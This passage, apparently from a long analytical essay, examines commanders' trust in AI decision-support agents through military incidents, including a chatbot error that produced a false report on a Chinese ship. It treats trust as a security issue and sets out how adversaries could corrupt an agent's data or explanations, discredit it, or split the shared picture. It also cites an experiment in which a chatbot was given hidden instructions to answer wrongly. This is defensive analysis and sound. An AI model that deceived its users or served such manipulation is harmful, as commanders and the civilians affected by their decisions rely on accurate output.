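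In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, and it recommended giving operators more control. The board noted that conditions were unusual, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its "missiles" would have been friendly aircraft. Petrov faced the same problem, but he knew enough about the system and American strategy to have reasons for doubt that Patriot crews had not been taught to look for.

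Trust was too high in the Tornado case, largely because of the Army. The battery's crew acted as they had been trained to, and it is hard to blame them for believing a warning that they could die within a minute. Automatic engagement makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could kill everyone at the battery, but it was a mistake to carry the same habits into a war where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

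### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Gupta's April opinion piece cites a reported toll of 168 people from the school, including schoolchildren. Keating, writing in October, puts the toll at more than 150, mostly children. According to Gupta, Reuters reported that American investigators believed US forces were responsible.

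The best-supported explanation is bad information about the site. Gupta cites a *Washington Post* report that the school was on a US target list and that a preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. The full investigation was still under way in April. Keating calls outdated data the likely cause, which fits a former senior defence official's statement to the *Post* that the site had probably been on American lists for years.

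Maven's role is much less certain. It suggested and ranked targets during the campaign, but the same former official warned against assuming that it had nominated the school. Maven could have been involved in several ways, with quite different implications for trust.

If Maven picked out the school as a new target and officers approved it without checking, they plainly trusted the machine too much. If Maven only ranked a site that people had listed years earlier, the officers may have trusted the old list, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could have passed on the same error. Maven could also have had no effect on the choice of the school but sped up the campaign so much that nobody rechecked old entries. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets that day in a barrage that Maven made possible. That averages one every 86 seconds over 24 hours, although staffs can prepare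 targets long before a war begins.

The evidence is not enough to support Gupta's argument that the episode shows how much undue weight people give the output of such systems once they are part of the workflow, whoever first nominated the school. That would require knowing what the approving officers saw on their screens, how long they spent on the school, and whether they would have checked an entry that reached them on paper. Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, which suggests that the company saw room for improvement there but does not establish what happened in Minab.

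### The false report on a Chinese ship

The role of software is much clearer in another episode from the same war. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began preparing to stop the ship. The report was wrong because of a chatbot's error. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

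According to Ynetnews, which gives one of the fuller summaries of their account, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

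Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the planned operation, when they discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four people told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the military called off the operation once officials had found the mistake.

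CNN names none of its sources, and the many other articles about the episode draw on the same report, so they don't independently confirm it. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", though the second claim is that person's opinion. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* rightly observes that there is too little public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash. Some later coverage also exaggerates the story. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* refers in its headline to nuclear arms on board, but the report described by CNN's sources concerned components.

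CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and neither its name nor the exact date is public, as Perfil notes. Nobody has said publicly what checks the report went through, whether the analyst suspected an error, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The time between the report and the planned boarding is also unknown, so one can't say how far haste was to blame.

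### How the format hid the chatbot

The commander in the freighter example knows that the 80 percent comes from software, so he can ask how it merged the tracks. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had an intelligence report in the usual format, and apparently nothing prompted them to ask a similar question. The format seems to have made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

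The analyst's first use of AI produced the error, and the second made it credible. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged and said where it came from, someone would probably have asked to see the manifest. But readers of a finished report assume that a trained person has found the sources, compared them and worded the conclusion to match their strength.

Readers could once reasonably assume that a polished report had been carefully checked, because writing one took work that gave the analyst a chance to notice gaps. Suppose half of all findings are carefully checked. Before AI, 95 percent of the careful findings become polished reports, but only 30 percent of the careless ones do, because analysts often discover the flaws while writing them up. Out of 200 findings, that gives 95 careful reports and 30 careless ones, so a polished report has a 76 percent chance of having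 been checked. If AI can polish 95 percent of both kinds, the chance drops to 50 percent, the same as before the reader opened the document, so polish is no longer evidence of checking.

Mixing the sources may have made this worse. Officers tend to have good reasons to take signals intelligence seriously, and they would be more cautious about something from a website. When a chatbot combines the two into one conclusion, a reader may give the whole conclusion the trust that only the signals intelligence deserves.

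The officers trusted the intelligence service, whose reports they had used for years, and unknowingly extended that trust to a chatbot. Lee and See's point that people trust roles explains why trusting the service normally works. A commander can't recheck every report, and an intelligence service exists partly so that he doesn't have to. But calibrated trust requires knowing what one is trusting. An officer who has learned that chatbots invent things can't apply that knowledge to a chatbot he doesn't know about. In Luhmann's terms, the officers had confidence in the chatbot rather than trust, because they never considered the risk.

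Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who knew that the answer came from a machine, although it isn't known how carefully the analyst read it. The label doesn't fit the officers well, because they thought they were following a colleague's judgement and might well have been more sceptical of a machine's. It fits Keating's other example, Israel's targeting system Lavender, much better, because the military personnel using it knew that they were approving a machine's work. He cites the Israeli magazine *+972*, which reported that they often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

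In 2026, the officers received a machine's mistake as if it were human analysis, the reverse of what happened in the control room of the Vincennes, where a human mistake reached the captain as if it were the machine's data. In both cases, the people deciding were at least one step removed from the evidence, and what they heard sounded more certain than it was.

The officers could have checked, since other officials evidently had access to the underlying intelligence and found the mistake when they finally looked. This counts in favour of human oversight, because the analyst's error passed through several people and still did not lead to a boarding. But a near miss is weak evidence about errors that nobody caught, and one source told CNN that this was not an isolated case, according to Ynetnews. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use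 different tools and have no common rules for verifying what AI produces. Several veteran intelligence officials said that the technology adds to the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may question it less.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the account. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN before publication. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reports what a Defense Department official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press later that day. The official said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day and is committed to the "rigorous verification" of all intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged operational plans. President Trump barred CNN and two other news organisations from the White House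 the same day over what he called fake news, but did not say whether this story was a reason.

### Data, procedure or haste

One could reasonably object that trust in machines explains very little of this. On this view, Minab happened because a list wasn't updated, and the Patriot crews lacked a communications link and had badly chosen software criteria. The Vincennes had a display that conveyed too little and a captain in the middle of a gunfight. The case of the Chinese ship would be one of careless analysis, which is nothing new. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers", who did not brief others on the uncertainty in their data or even ask where the data came from.

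The objection has force because it is easy to say afterwards that people trusted the machine too much. Everyone who acts on false information has trusted some source. To blame trust in a machine specifically, one has to show that the same people would have checked or doubted the same claim if it had come from somewhere else.

By that standard, Minab is unproven, because officers who accepted an outdated entry from Maven might have accepted it just as readily from a printed list. The Vincennes does not meet the standard at all. The Tornado partly meets it, because the inquiry found that training had taught the Patriot crew to trust the system, and a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited. But a working link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado without any change in the crew's attitude.

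In the case of the Chinese ship, the officers did not trust a machine too much in any ordinary sense, because they would have believed the same report from a human analyst, which is roughly what they thought they had. No public evidence settles whether the analyst would have looked harder at the same conclusion from a colleague. Schneider thinks the old problem has changed, because AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment with far less visibility into where the data come from. A careless officer in 1995 could at least have been asked which intercept mentioned nuclear components, and he would have had to find it or admit that he couldn't. An analyst who has only the chatbot's answer may be unable to say, and may not realise this until somebody asks.

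Haste also affects decisions partly through trust, because people in a hurry have to rely on what they already believe about the source. It didn't put the school on a target list or cause the misreading of the manifest. Petrov could check the alarm against what he knew about nuclear strategy in a few seconds because he had done the thinking years before. Nobody can work out the contents of a ship's hold that way, so someone has to open the manifest.

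No adversary is known to have attacked trust in any of these five crises. Sunlight caused the false launch warnings of 1983, and the Patriots' targets were friendly aircraft. Iranian gunboats helped create the confusion around the Vincennes, but the Navy's investigation did not find that Iran had faked the airliner's signals. The public evidence on Minab points to old American data. The Chinese ship is the least certain case because nobody has publicly explained why the chatbot misidentified the cargo, but the published accounts of what CNN's sources said do not suggest that anyone planted the information.

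## Why trust is treated as a security issue

Desclaux's claim that trust is a security issue rests on reasoning about what an enemy could do and gain, because he named no case in which an enemy had attacked a commander's trust in software, and none of the five crises includes one. The claim's strength depends on what counts as cognitive warfare and on four premises that he never sets out in order.

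### What counts as cognitive warfare

The volume edited by Claverie and colleagues opens by defining cognitive warfare as a combination of "cyber-psychology", the use of neuroscience as a weapon, and "cyber-influence". It aims to change how soldiers, politicians and other decision-makers perceive the world and reason about it, so that they decide or act differently, to the attacker's advantage. The definition covers human intelligence, alone or in groups, and "artificial or augmented intelligence in hybrid systems". A commander working with a decision-support agent fits that last phrase well.

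Other chapters are less consistent. Bernard Claverie and François du Cluzel, who works at NATO's Innovation Hub, describe cognitive warfare as the art of using technology to alter the cognition of human targets. Their description leaves out the software. Desclaux puts "Cyber Warfare" in brackets after "cognitive warfare", as if the two were the same, but Claverie and du Cluzel distinguish them. General Eric Autellet, then France's deputy chief of defence, writes in his chapter that the concept "has yet to be defined".

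According to Claverie and du Cluzel, cyber warfare tries to control, alter or destroy digital tools, while cognitive warfare deliberately targets how people's brains process information. Psychological operations mostly use messages to change what an audience believes or feels. Cognitive warfare also tries to change how people think, and Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, insists that it is not merely "PSYOPS with better tools". Information warfare is a contest over the information itself, and the NATO volume describes cognitive warfare as combining the methods of information warfare with psychology and neuroscience.

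In the freighter case, crashing the headquarters' servers would be an obvious cyberattack. Broadcasting a false position for the ship would be information warfare, and sending the boarding party messages that their government will abandon them if anything goes wrong would be a psychological operation. Cognitive warfare could use any of these methods. Suppose the enemy corrupts the tracks of five harmless fishing boats over three weeks and makes sure the staff find out. The false tracks do little damage themselves, but when the agent correctly warns about the freighter, the commander remembers the fishing boats and holds back.

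That example is also a cyberattack, so only the attacker's aim makes it cognitive warfare. Investigators usually find the aim harder to establish than the intrusion.

### NATO's revisions and the Chinese version

NATO has revised its concept of cognitive warfare since 2021. An early version, quoted in 360isr's *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, described activities that affect attitudes and behaviour in coordination with other instruments of power. In July 2024, NATO's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* presented the problem mainly as online lies that undermine public trust in the alliance. According to Small Wars Journal, the concept that NATO approved in 2025 defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority" and covers military and non-military activities.

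Tanna Krewson, the architect of that concept, writes that cognitive warfare targets both "human and machine cognition", which includes software. One of the examples in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) is partly about military command. In Syria, Russia faked communications and jammed drone feeds to make it harder for commanders to act decisively, though Krewson does not discuss their trust in software. Her examples from Mozambique and Taiwan are about governments and populations. She calls the military a "hard target" that can anticipate and neutralise attempts to disrupt its decisions, and considers civil society much easier to attack. If she is right, an enemy might gain more by turning voters against a naval deployment than by undermining a commander's trust in an agent. The episode with the Chinese ship suggests that headquarters may be easier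 to disrupt than she thinks, since a chatbot's mistake led the military to launch aircraft without any known attack.

According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, China describes cognitive warfare as using public opinion, psychological operations and legal influence to achieve victory. These correspond to the "three warfares" that the Chinese military adopted in 2003, none of which is specifically about trust in software. The command also mentions a Chinese sensor bracelet that records soldiers' emotional changes and psychological states to judge whether they are ready for combat, which is close to the monitoring of commanders that Desclaux proposes. But this is NATO's summary of a competitor's thinking, and it includes little about how Chinese officers see the relationship between a commander and an agent.

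### Four premises

Desclaux's argument can be set out like this:

1. Commanders in a crisis can no longer do without decision-support agents.
2. Commander and agent perform well together only if the commander's trust is calibrated.
3. Outsiders can shift that trust.
4. An adversary gains from a shift in either direction.

The relationship is therefore a target and needs protection.

Desclaux argues for the first two at length and only touches on the others.

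### Whether commanders have to depend on agents

Desclaux calls the help of intelligent systems "indispensable", but dependence on them is arguably a choice, since navies stopped suspicious ships long before software advised them. A headquarters could watch fewer ships, keep a plot by hand or accept slower decisions. The human planners in Las Vegas took about 19 minutes, which is slow compared with the software but still within the freighter's hour. Some of the dependence may also come from policy, because Hegseth's strategy ties funding partly to how much people use a system.

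Governments decide years in advance whether to rely on AI agents, and commanders cannot reverse that decision during a crisis. If a headquarters has cut its analysts from four to one, it cannot bring the other three back within the hour. Doing without an agent is also a greater disadvantage when the opponent has a fast one.

"Indispensable" is therefore too strong, but the argument still holds if commanders rely heavily on agents in practice. However, an enemy gains much less by making a staff doubt its agent when the staff can still do the agent's work by hand, such as sorting two hundred ships.

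### Whether reliability matters more than trust

Balis and O'Neill argue that trust depends on more than performance and reliability, so solving the problems of data integrity and interpretability will not be enough to secure it. In their view, armed forces also have to change their organisation, culture and leadership. An engineer might disagree and say that the real task is to make the agent reliable. On that view, a commander who blindly follows an agent that is right 99 times out of 100 will do very well, and his trust will hardly need calibrating.

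The case for treating trust as a security issue is stronger when an enemy is involved. Suppose the agent is right 95 percent of the time, the staff working without it are right 75 percent of the time, and an attacker who gets into the agent can reduce its accuracy to 40 percent. The table shows how often the commander reaches the right answer.

| State of the agent | Commander follows the agent | Commander follows the staff |
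|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 75% |
| Corrupted | 40% | 75% |

An attacker can reduce a commander's accuracy from 95 to 75 percent without touching the software, by convincing him that someone has tampered with it. The engineers would find nothing wrong, because the agent is still as reliable as before. If the attacker does corrupt the agent, a commander who notices and turns to his staff is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if he keeps relying on the agent. The agent's test score from before the attack would not help him notice.

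The engineer still has a good point. If the agent is corrupted and the commander can only choose between it and the staff, even well-judged trust cannot raise him above 75 percent. He can reach 95 percent only with a sound agent. Protecting the software therefore probably comes first, but the commander's judgement of it still needs protection too.

### Whether outsiders can shift a commander's trust

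The claim that outsiders can shift trust is the weakest of the four premises, because most of the evidence for it comes from laboratories. Researchers can change how much people rely on an adviser with a single sentence, as they did with the West Point cadets by describing it as well tested. But those researchers controlled everything the cadets saw, whereas an enemy would have to reach a commander through a guarded network or through the people around him.

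An enemy may be able to weaken officers' trust in an agent without breaking into any system. CNN's report on the Chinese ship probably made some officers warier of chatbots. That report was journalism, but an enemy could spread an invented story of the same kind, or publicise only the true stories in which the software failed. It is unclear how much such stories change what officers do with an agent during a crisis.

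Another reply is that known attacks are rare because successful ones look like ordinary doubt. Claverie and du Cluzel call cognitive warfare "essentially invisible" and say that only its impact can be seen. This may be true, but the argument is dangerous. If a lack of evidence is treated as a sign that the enemy is succeeding, nothing could count against the claim, and any officer who distrusts a bad system could look like a victim of manipulation.

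Military forecasters expected such attacks well before the NATO meeting. *War of 2050* (2015), a workshop report, predicted that undetected misinformation would create mistrust and delay decisions on mid-century battlefields. Because this is a forecast, it is not evidence that the attacks work.

### What an adversary gains from distrust

Deception can create unwarranted trust or unwarranted distrust, as *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) points out about computer networks. An enemy's gain from false trust is obvious, since the commander may board the wrong ship. The gain from distrust is less obvious, because a suspicious commander could check the agent's work.

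Alexander Kott, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains why checking can itself do harm. When people in an organisation suspect deception, they verify what they hear and divide information into compartments. Both precautions are sensible, but they slow decisions and can eventually stop the organisation from acting in time. Kott draws on historical examples and on control theory, which studies how a system such as an autopilot measures and corrects its errors. In the NATO volume, Buchler summarises Kott's work on the "breakdown of control", the title of a chapter in *Information Warfare and Organizational Decision-Making*.

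Suppose the headquarters in the freighter example receives twelve questions an hour and needs four minutes for each, so the staff are busy for 48 minutes of each hour. After a scare about corrupted tracks, the commander orders a two-minute check of every answer. Each question now takes six minutes, so the staff can finish only ten an hour and the backlog grows by two every hour. After five hours, ten questions are waiting. If the freighter appears then and the staff take questions in order, they will reach it an hour later, just as it enters territorial waters, even if the enemy corrupted nothing that day.

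The backlog could grow faster than this, because late answers create new questions. For example, a ship that has moved since the last report has to be found again. Buchler lists such self-reinforcing errors among the signs of a breakdown, along with excessive timidity and aggression. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018) describes several related malfunctions. An organisation may demand too much evidence and make too few decisions, or do the reverse. A bad decision in one part may spread to others. People may also keep busy with work that looks productive locally but brings no decision closer, such as rechecking fishing boats instead of tracking the freighter.

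The staff can keep up if they check only the three most suspicious of the twelve ships, which takes 54 minutes. They fall behind when they distrust everything the agent reports, so an enemy would want the commander to doubt the agent as a whole and not just one of its functions.

Kott's theory is about organisations in general, so applying it to trust in an agent is an inference, though a reasonable one. *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021), a Canadian military model of trust in autonomous systems, similarly holds that without trust, team members waste time and energy rechecking work and decisions, and share less information.

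Krewson offers a real case of an enemy who benefited from doubt. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Russian media and diplomats suggested that it might have been staged. She argues that this campaign made the intelligence less clear and helped stall American strikes. But the British parliament had voted against military action, and President Obama faced an uncertain vote in Congress, so doubts about the evidence were at most part of the reason for the delay. The case also didn't involve trust in software, so it shows only that delay can be valuable to an adversary, which is one part of the argument.

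*Cognitive Warfare: Definition, Framework, and Case Study* (2026) includes a war-game scenario in which an attacker tries to delay decisions and make errors more likely over 72 hours. Over weeks and months, the attacker also tries to lower trust in official institutions and raise the credibility of unofficial channels. The plan is plausible, but the scenario is not evidence that it would work, and the attacker targets institutions rather than decision-support agents.

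### The command-and-control triangle

The NATO volume's model of command includes digital systems. In a triangle that Claverie and Desclaux published in 2016, command and control rests on informational dominance, "cyber confidence" and decisional superiority. For the freighter, this means knowing more than the opponent about where the ship has been, having digital systems the staff can depend on, and making a better decision in time. According to the volume, decisional superiority is the preferred target, and attackers will try to reach it through psychological and cyber action. If the commander loses confidence in the merged tracks, for example, his decision suffers even if all the facts he needs are still on the screen.

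One corner of the triangle is labelled "cyber confidence" in the diagram but called "information processing security" in the text. Security is a property of the system, while confidence is an attitude of its users. An attacker who only spreads rumours about the agent damages users' confidence without affecting the system's security. The triangle is therefore a good reason to protect digital systems, but it does not establish whether trust in them needs separate protection.

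### When a loss of trust helps the commander

The premise that an adversary gains from a shift in trust "in either direction" is also too broad. An adversary gains only when trust moves away from the level the agent's reliability warrants. If a commander is following a corrupted agent, news of the intrusion lowers his trust and raises his accuracy from 40 to 75 percent, which hurts the adversary. A clumsy attack that the staff discover may therefore move trust closer to the warranted level.

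An enemy would find it hard to corrupt the agent and spread doubt about it at the same time, because the corruption is useful only while the commander still believes the agent. Two branches of the same enemy service could easily ruin each other's work if each tried a different approach.

Even with that correction, the argument shows only that trust is worth attacking under some conditions. An enemy might still find it easier to jam the radio link or bribe a clerk, and Desclaux does not compare the difficulty of these attacks. The argument therefore justifies some protection but does not establish how much.

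### Two objections to the framing

Some critics think "cognitive warfare" is too broad to guide anyone. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, criticise NATO's concept for "conceptual stretching" and for boundaries that blur into neighbouring ideas. The criticism fits the 2022 volume, in which Claverie and du Cluzel list influencing elections, disrupting water supplies and stealing passwords among the possible objectives, and say companies already use such methods on potential customers.

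Krewson distinguishes cognitive warfare, whose core objective is to influence thinking, from hybrid warfare, which coordinates many instruments of power. But she also says that cognitive warfare can use any means, in any domain, at any stage of a competition, so her definition excludes very little. A watch officer who is told that he is a target of cognitive warfare still does not know whether to check his radar tracks or his phone.

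However, Desclaux's argument does not need the term "cognitive warfare". Replacing it with "deliberate attempts to make commanders misjudge their software" makes the premises no stronger or weaker. The narrower wording is easier to test and gives a headquarters a better idea of what to look for.

The more serious worry is that calling trust a security asset will discourage justified doubt. If the enemy wants officers to distrust the agent, a lieutenant who says its tracks look wrong may seem to be helping the enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to trust its system and should have doubted it more. Even the Russian campaign after Ghouta, as Krewson notes, drew on mistrust left by the false claims about Iraqi weapons, which people had good reason to remember.

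The usual reply, which is right in principle, is that armed forces should protect the accuracy of commanders' trust rather than its level. Balis and O'Neill, for instance, want commanders to understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them. But use of the agent is much easier to count than justified rejections of its advice, so a programme meant to protect accuracy could, under pressure to show results, end up trying to increase trust.

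### Security as a condition of trust

In IMPACTS, security is one of the conditions a system must meet before people can trust it. Hou (2020), in *IMPACT*, listed six conditions: intention, measurability, predictability, agility, communication and transparency. In the 2021 version, Hou and colleagues replaced predictability with performance and agility with adaptivity. They also added security, because intruders can reach a network from anywhere in the world and because software that learns from data can be manipulated in many ways. The freighter's agent would have to share the commander's goal, let people measure what it does, perform reliably, adapt to the situation, communicate in both directions, show its reasoning and withstand attack.

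According to IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine (2022), a secure system must behave as designed even under attack, and its designers should explain the protective measures to users in suitable detail. But this is not enough, because an agent working as designed will still get the freighter's position wrong if the ship broadcasts a false one.

People also trust systems that do not meet all seven conditions, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. The list therefore works better as a description of trustworthiness than of what leads people to trust. Hou and colleagues used it to design a decision aid for choosing targets, and experts who tried the aid in a large exercise with several unmanned vehicles responded positively. Their response suggests that the aid was useful, but it cannot show which of the seven conditions mattered or whether trust would have stayed accurate under attack.

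More recently, *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) proposed a system that continually evaluates and calibrates trust between a person and an AI. This is closer to what Desclaux's argument requires than a list of ways to win trust. Such a system would have to estimate how much the officer trusts the agent and how much the agent deserves that trust, and an attacker will try to hide how trustworthy the agent really is.

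*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, approaches the problem from the commander's side and argues that the main weakness is timing. At present, machines gather and process information at the start of the decision cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people do everything in between at human speed. The headquarters looks at the outside world only a few times, so its assessment may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

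Murray and colleagues propose moving the human above the decision cycle. The commander would set the intent, the limits and the criteria for engagement, and machines would observe, interpret and execute within them, updating the picture of the situation far more often. The decision would stay under direct human control. They consider handing it to a machine an "unacceptable exchange" of accountability for speed.

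For the freighter, the present arrangement might give the commander three updates in an hour, and he could miss a change of course between them. With an update every minute, he would see the ship turn almost at once. The proposal is also careful about who makes the decision, but it is untested. It would make the commander depend more on the agent's interpretation, because he would do less of the interpreting himself, and the automation conundrum would therefore apply to more of the cycle.

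IMPACTS is meant to make the agent worthy of trust. Murray and colleagues arrange the work so that the commander has to trust the agent with more, and their proposal therefore needs something like the IMPACTS security condition to be safe. Under their arrangement, a commander who begins to suspect the agent would have sixty updates to check in an hour instead of the present three.

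## How an adversary can damage the relationship

An adversary gains when a commander trusts the agent more or less than it deserves. It can cause this by manipulating the agent, the agent's reputation, the commander, or the picture of events that commander and agent share.

| What the attacker changes | Example with the freighter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its data | The agent attaches another ship's signal gap to the freighter | Officers trust advice that no longer deserves it |
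| The agent's reputation | Officers hear an exaggerated account of a break-in | Officers ignore sound advice |
| The officer's information or workload | A false phone call, or hundreds of alarms at once | The officer misinforms the agent or stops checking it |
| The shared picture | The agent has the ship turning north, while the commander has it heading south | The two work on different problems |

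### Corrupting the agent or its data

An attacker who corrupts an agent exploits the trust it has earned. Suppose the agent has merged tracks correctly for six months, so the watch officer has sensibly stopped checking every merge. If an intruder then makes it merge the wrong two tracks, the officer trusts it as much as he did the day before, even though it is no longer reliable.

An attacker may not need to break into the software, since false data from radar, satellites, broadcast signals or ownership registers can have the same effect.

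Officers may well follow a corrupted agent even when they could see the mistake. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, an Air Force thesis (Daly, 2002), describes a 1997 study by Conejo and Wickens of pilots who used an Army target recognition aid. The aid sometimes pointed at the wrong object, and the pilots were still very likely to choose it, even though they knew what the true target was and could see it on the display. The errors were part of the study and not an enemy's work, but a pilot in the cockpit could not have told the difference.

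The closest evidence on language models is an experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which people became less accurate when given access to a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show how officers would perform if they had worked with an agent for months and been warned that someone might tamper with it.

An attacker could also leave the agent's answers alone and tamper with its explanations. If the agent is already wrong about one ship in ten, the attacker only has to make those mistakes sound convincing. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, which suggests that this could work. Testing the agent's accuracy would not reveal the tampering.

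Corruption works best when it is rare. Suppose a sound agent makes about ten mistakes in every hundred recommendations, though chance could easily make it seven or thirteen. An intruder who makes the agent wrong in two of those hundred cases adds at most two mistakes, so the staff could hardly notice the change from the agent's accuracy. Those two cases may still be enough for the enemy if one of them is the freighter.

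### Why discrediting can be cheap

The same small amount of tampering can do far more damage if the commander finds out about it and overreacts. Suppose that his staff, working without the agent, are right 75 percent of the time, and that tampered advice is always wrong. If *t* is the share of recommendations that the enemy has tampered with, a commander who always follows the agent is right

0.9 × (1 − *t*)

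of the time. He should drop the agent only if this is below 0.75, which happens when *t* is more than one in six.

| Share tampered with | Right if he follows the agent | Right if he follows the staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% |
| 2% (the true share) | 88.2% | 75% |
| 16.7% (break-even) | 75% | 75% |
| 20% (what he fears) | 72% | 75% |

After a publicised breach, the commander fears that the enemy has tampered with 20 percent of the agent's advice. Given that belief, he is right to drop the agent. But the true share is 2 percent, so dropping the agent lowers his accuracy by 13.2 points. The tampering had lowered it by only 1.8 points, about a seventh as much.

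When engineers have found two false recommendations, the commander has reason to fear there are more, because the engineers may be unable to tell him how many they missed. The attacker can make this fear worse by claiming a larger breach than the real one. Claiming a breach that never happened could have the same effect if the commander believes it.

The staff's accuracy may be lower than 75 percent, since they would suddenly have to sort two hundred ships by hand. If it fell to 60 percent, dropping the agent would make sense only if the enemy had tampered with more than a third of its advice. If the enemy had tampered with 2 percent, dropping the agent would reduce accuracy by 28 percentage points.

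The calculation also assumes that every recommendation is equally likely to be false, whereas a real enemy would choose which ones to falsify. Suppose that ten of a hundred recommendations concern suspicious ships and that both of the false ones are among those ten. The enemy has then tampered with 20 percent of the recommendations about suspicious ships and none of the rest. The best response is to ask the staff about the ten and keep using the agent for the other ninety, which gives an overall accuracy of 88.5 percent. A commander who fears that 20 percent of recommendations are false would therefore be right about the suspicious ships, which matter most, but wrong to apply that figure to every ship.

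### Overloading or misleading the officer

An officer who exchanges information with the agent can pass on an enemy's lies. In the earlier example, a phone call about a repaired transmitter lowered the estimated chance of mines from 80 to 57 percent. If the caller was working for the enemy, he changed the agent's estimate without touching a computer. The agent would show the officer a new figure that seemed to come from careful calculation, although it rested on the officer's mistake.

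Overload takes away the time for checking. An enemy might send dozens of small boats or set off many alarms, none of which has to deceive anyone for long. Daly cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people checked less and used the automation more as checking became more demanding. Overload therefore makes corruption more likely to succeed, because an officer who is too busy to open the two track segments will probably accept the merged track.

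### Breaking the shared picture

A commander and an agent can also fail together when each has good but different information. In the volume edited by Claverie and colleagues, the cognitive engineer Baptiste Prébot describes how teams build shared situation awareness, a common understanding of what is going on. He wrote mainly about people, but the model also fits a commander and an agent.

Prébot starts with the facts that more than one team member needs for a joint task. When such a fact changes, everyone's picture is out of date until somebody notices. He divides the time until everyone has noticed into two parts. Suppose the freighter turns north at 10:00, the agent registers the turn at 10:02 and the commander takes it in at 10:07. For the first two minutes, both have the same outdated picture, so their decisions fit together but may be wrong for the situation. For the next five minutes,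 their pictures differ, so the agent could be calculating a route to the north while the commander sends the helicopter south.

An attacker can prolong the time when the commander and the agent are both uninformed by jamming the radar, or the time when they disagree by delaying or changing the information that reaches one of them. Prébot points out that an attacker may be able to choose who receives which information and when, for example by sending contradictory information to teammates or to different levels of command. A frigate might then get one order from a headquarters that believes the ship has turned and another from one that doesn't.

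Discovering the attack causes a second kind of damage. People may stop trusting the source of the false information, the channel that carried it or the teammate who passed it on. Prébot argues that, over time, they may also lose confidence in their own judgement. A commander who once saw two screens show different positions for the same ship might afterwards ask for confirmation of every position, even when the screens agree.

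Agreement between the commander and the agent is poor evidence of safety. If an enemy gives both the same false information, their pictures of the situation will match but be wrong. A measure of how quickly team members reach a shared picture would still give this team a high score.

Prébot cites much research on how teams share information, but the attacks in his chapter are hypothetical. He reports no experiment that deliberately gave team members different pictures of the situation and measured the effect on their trust.

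### The Air Force's early research

The idea of attacking a commander's use of software is at least 25 years older than the NATO meeting. In 1996, the US Air Force began paying researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo to study "aided adversarial decision making", which means military decisions made with computer aids that an enemy may try to corrupt. The first report, *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998), examined an imaginary decision aid that closely resembles the freighter's agent. The aid merges data from many sensors and estimates what is happening and what the threats are, while a person makes the final interpretation.

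Llinas and colleagues traced what information each step of the merging depends on and where an enemy could interfere. They drew on a draft Air Force doctrine that placed the decisive battlefield in "the mind of the adversary decision maker", an idea close to what NATO later called cognitive warfare. One of the two subjects they recommended for further study was how people come to trust automation.

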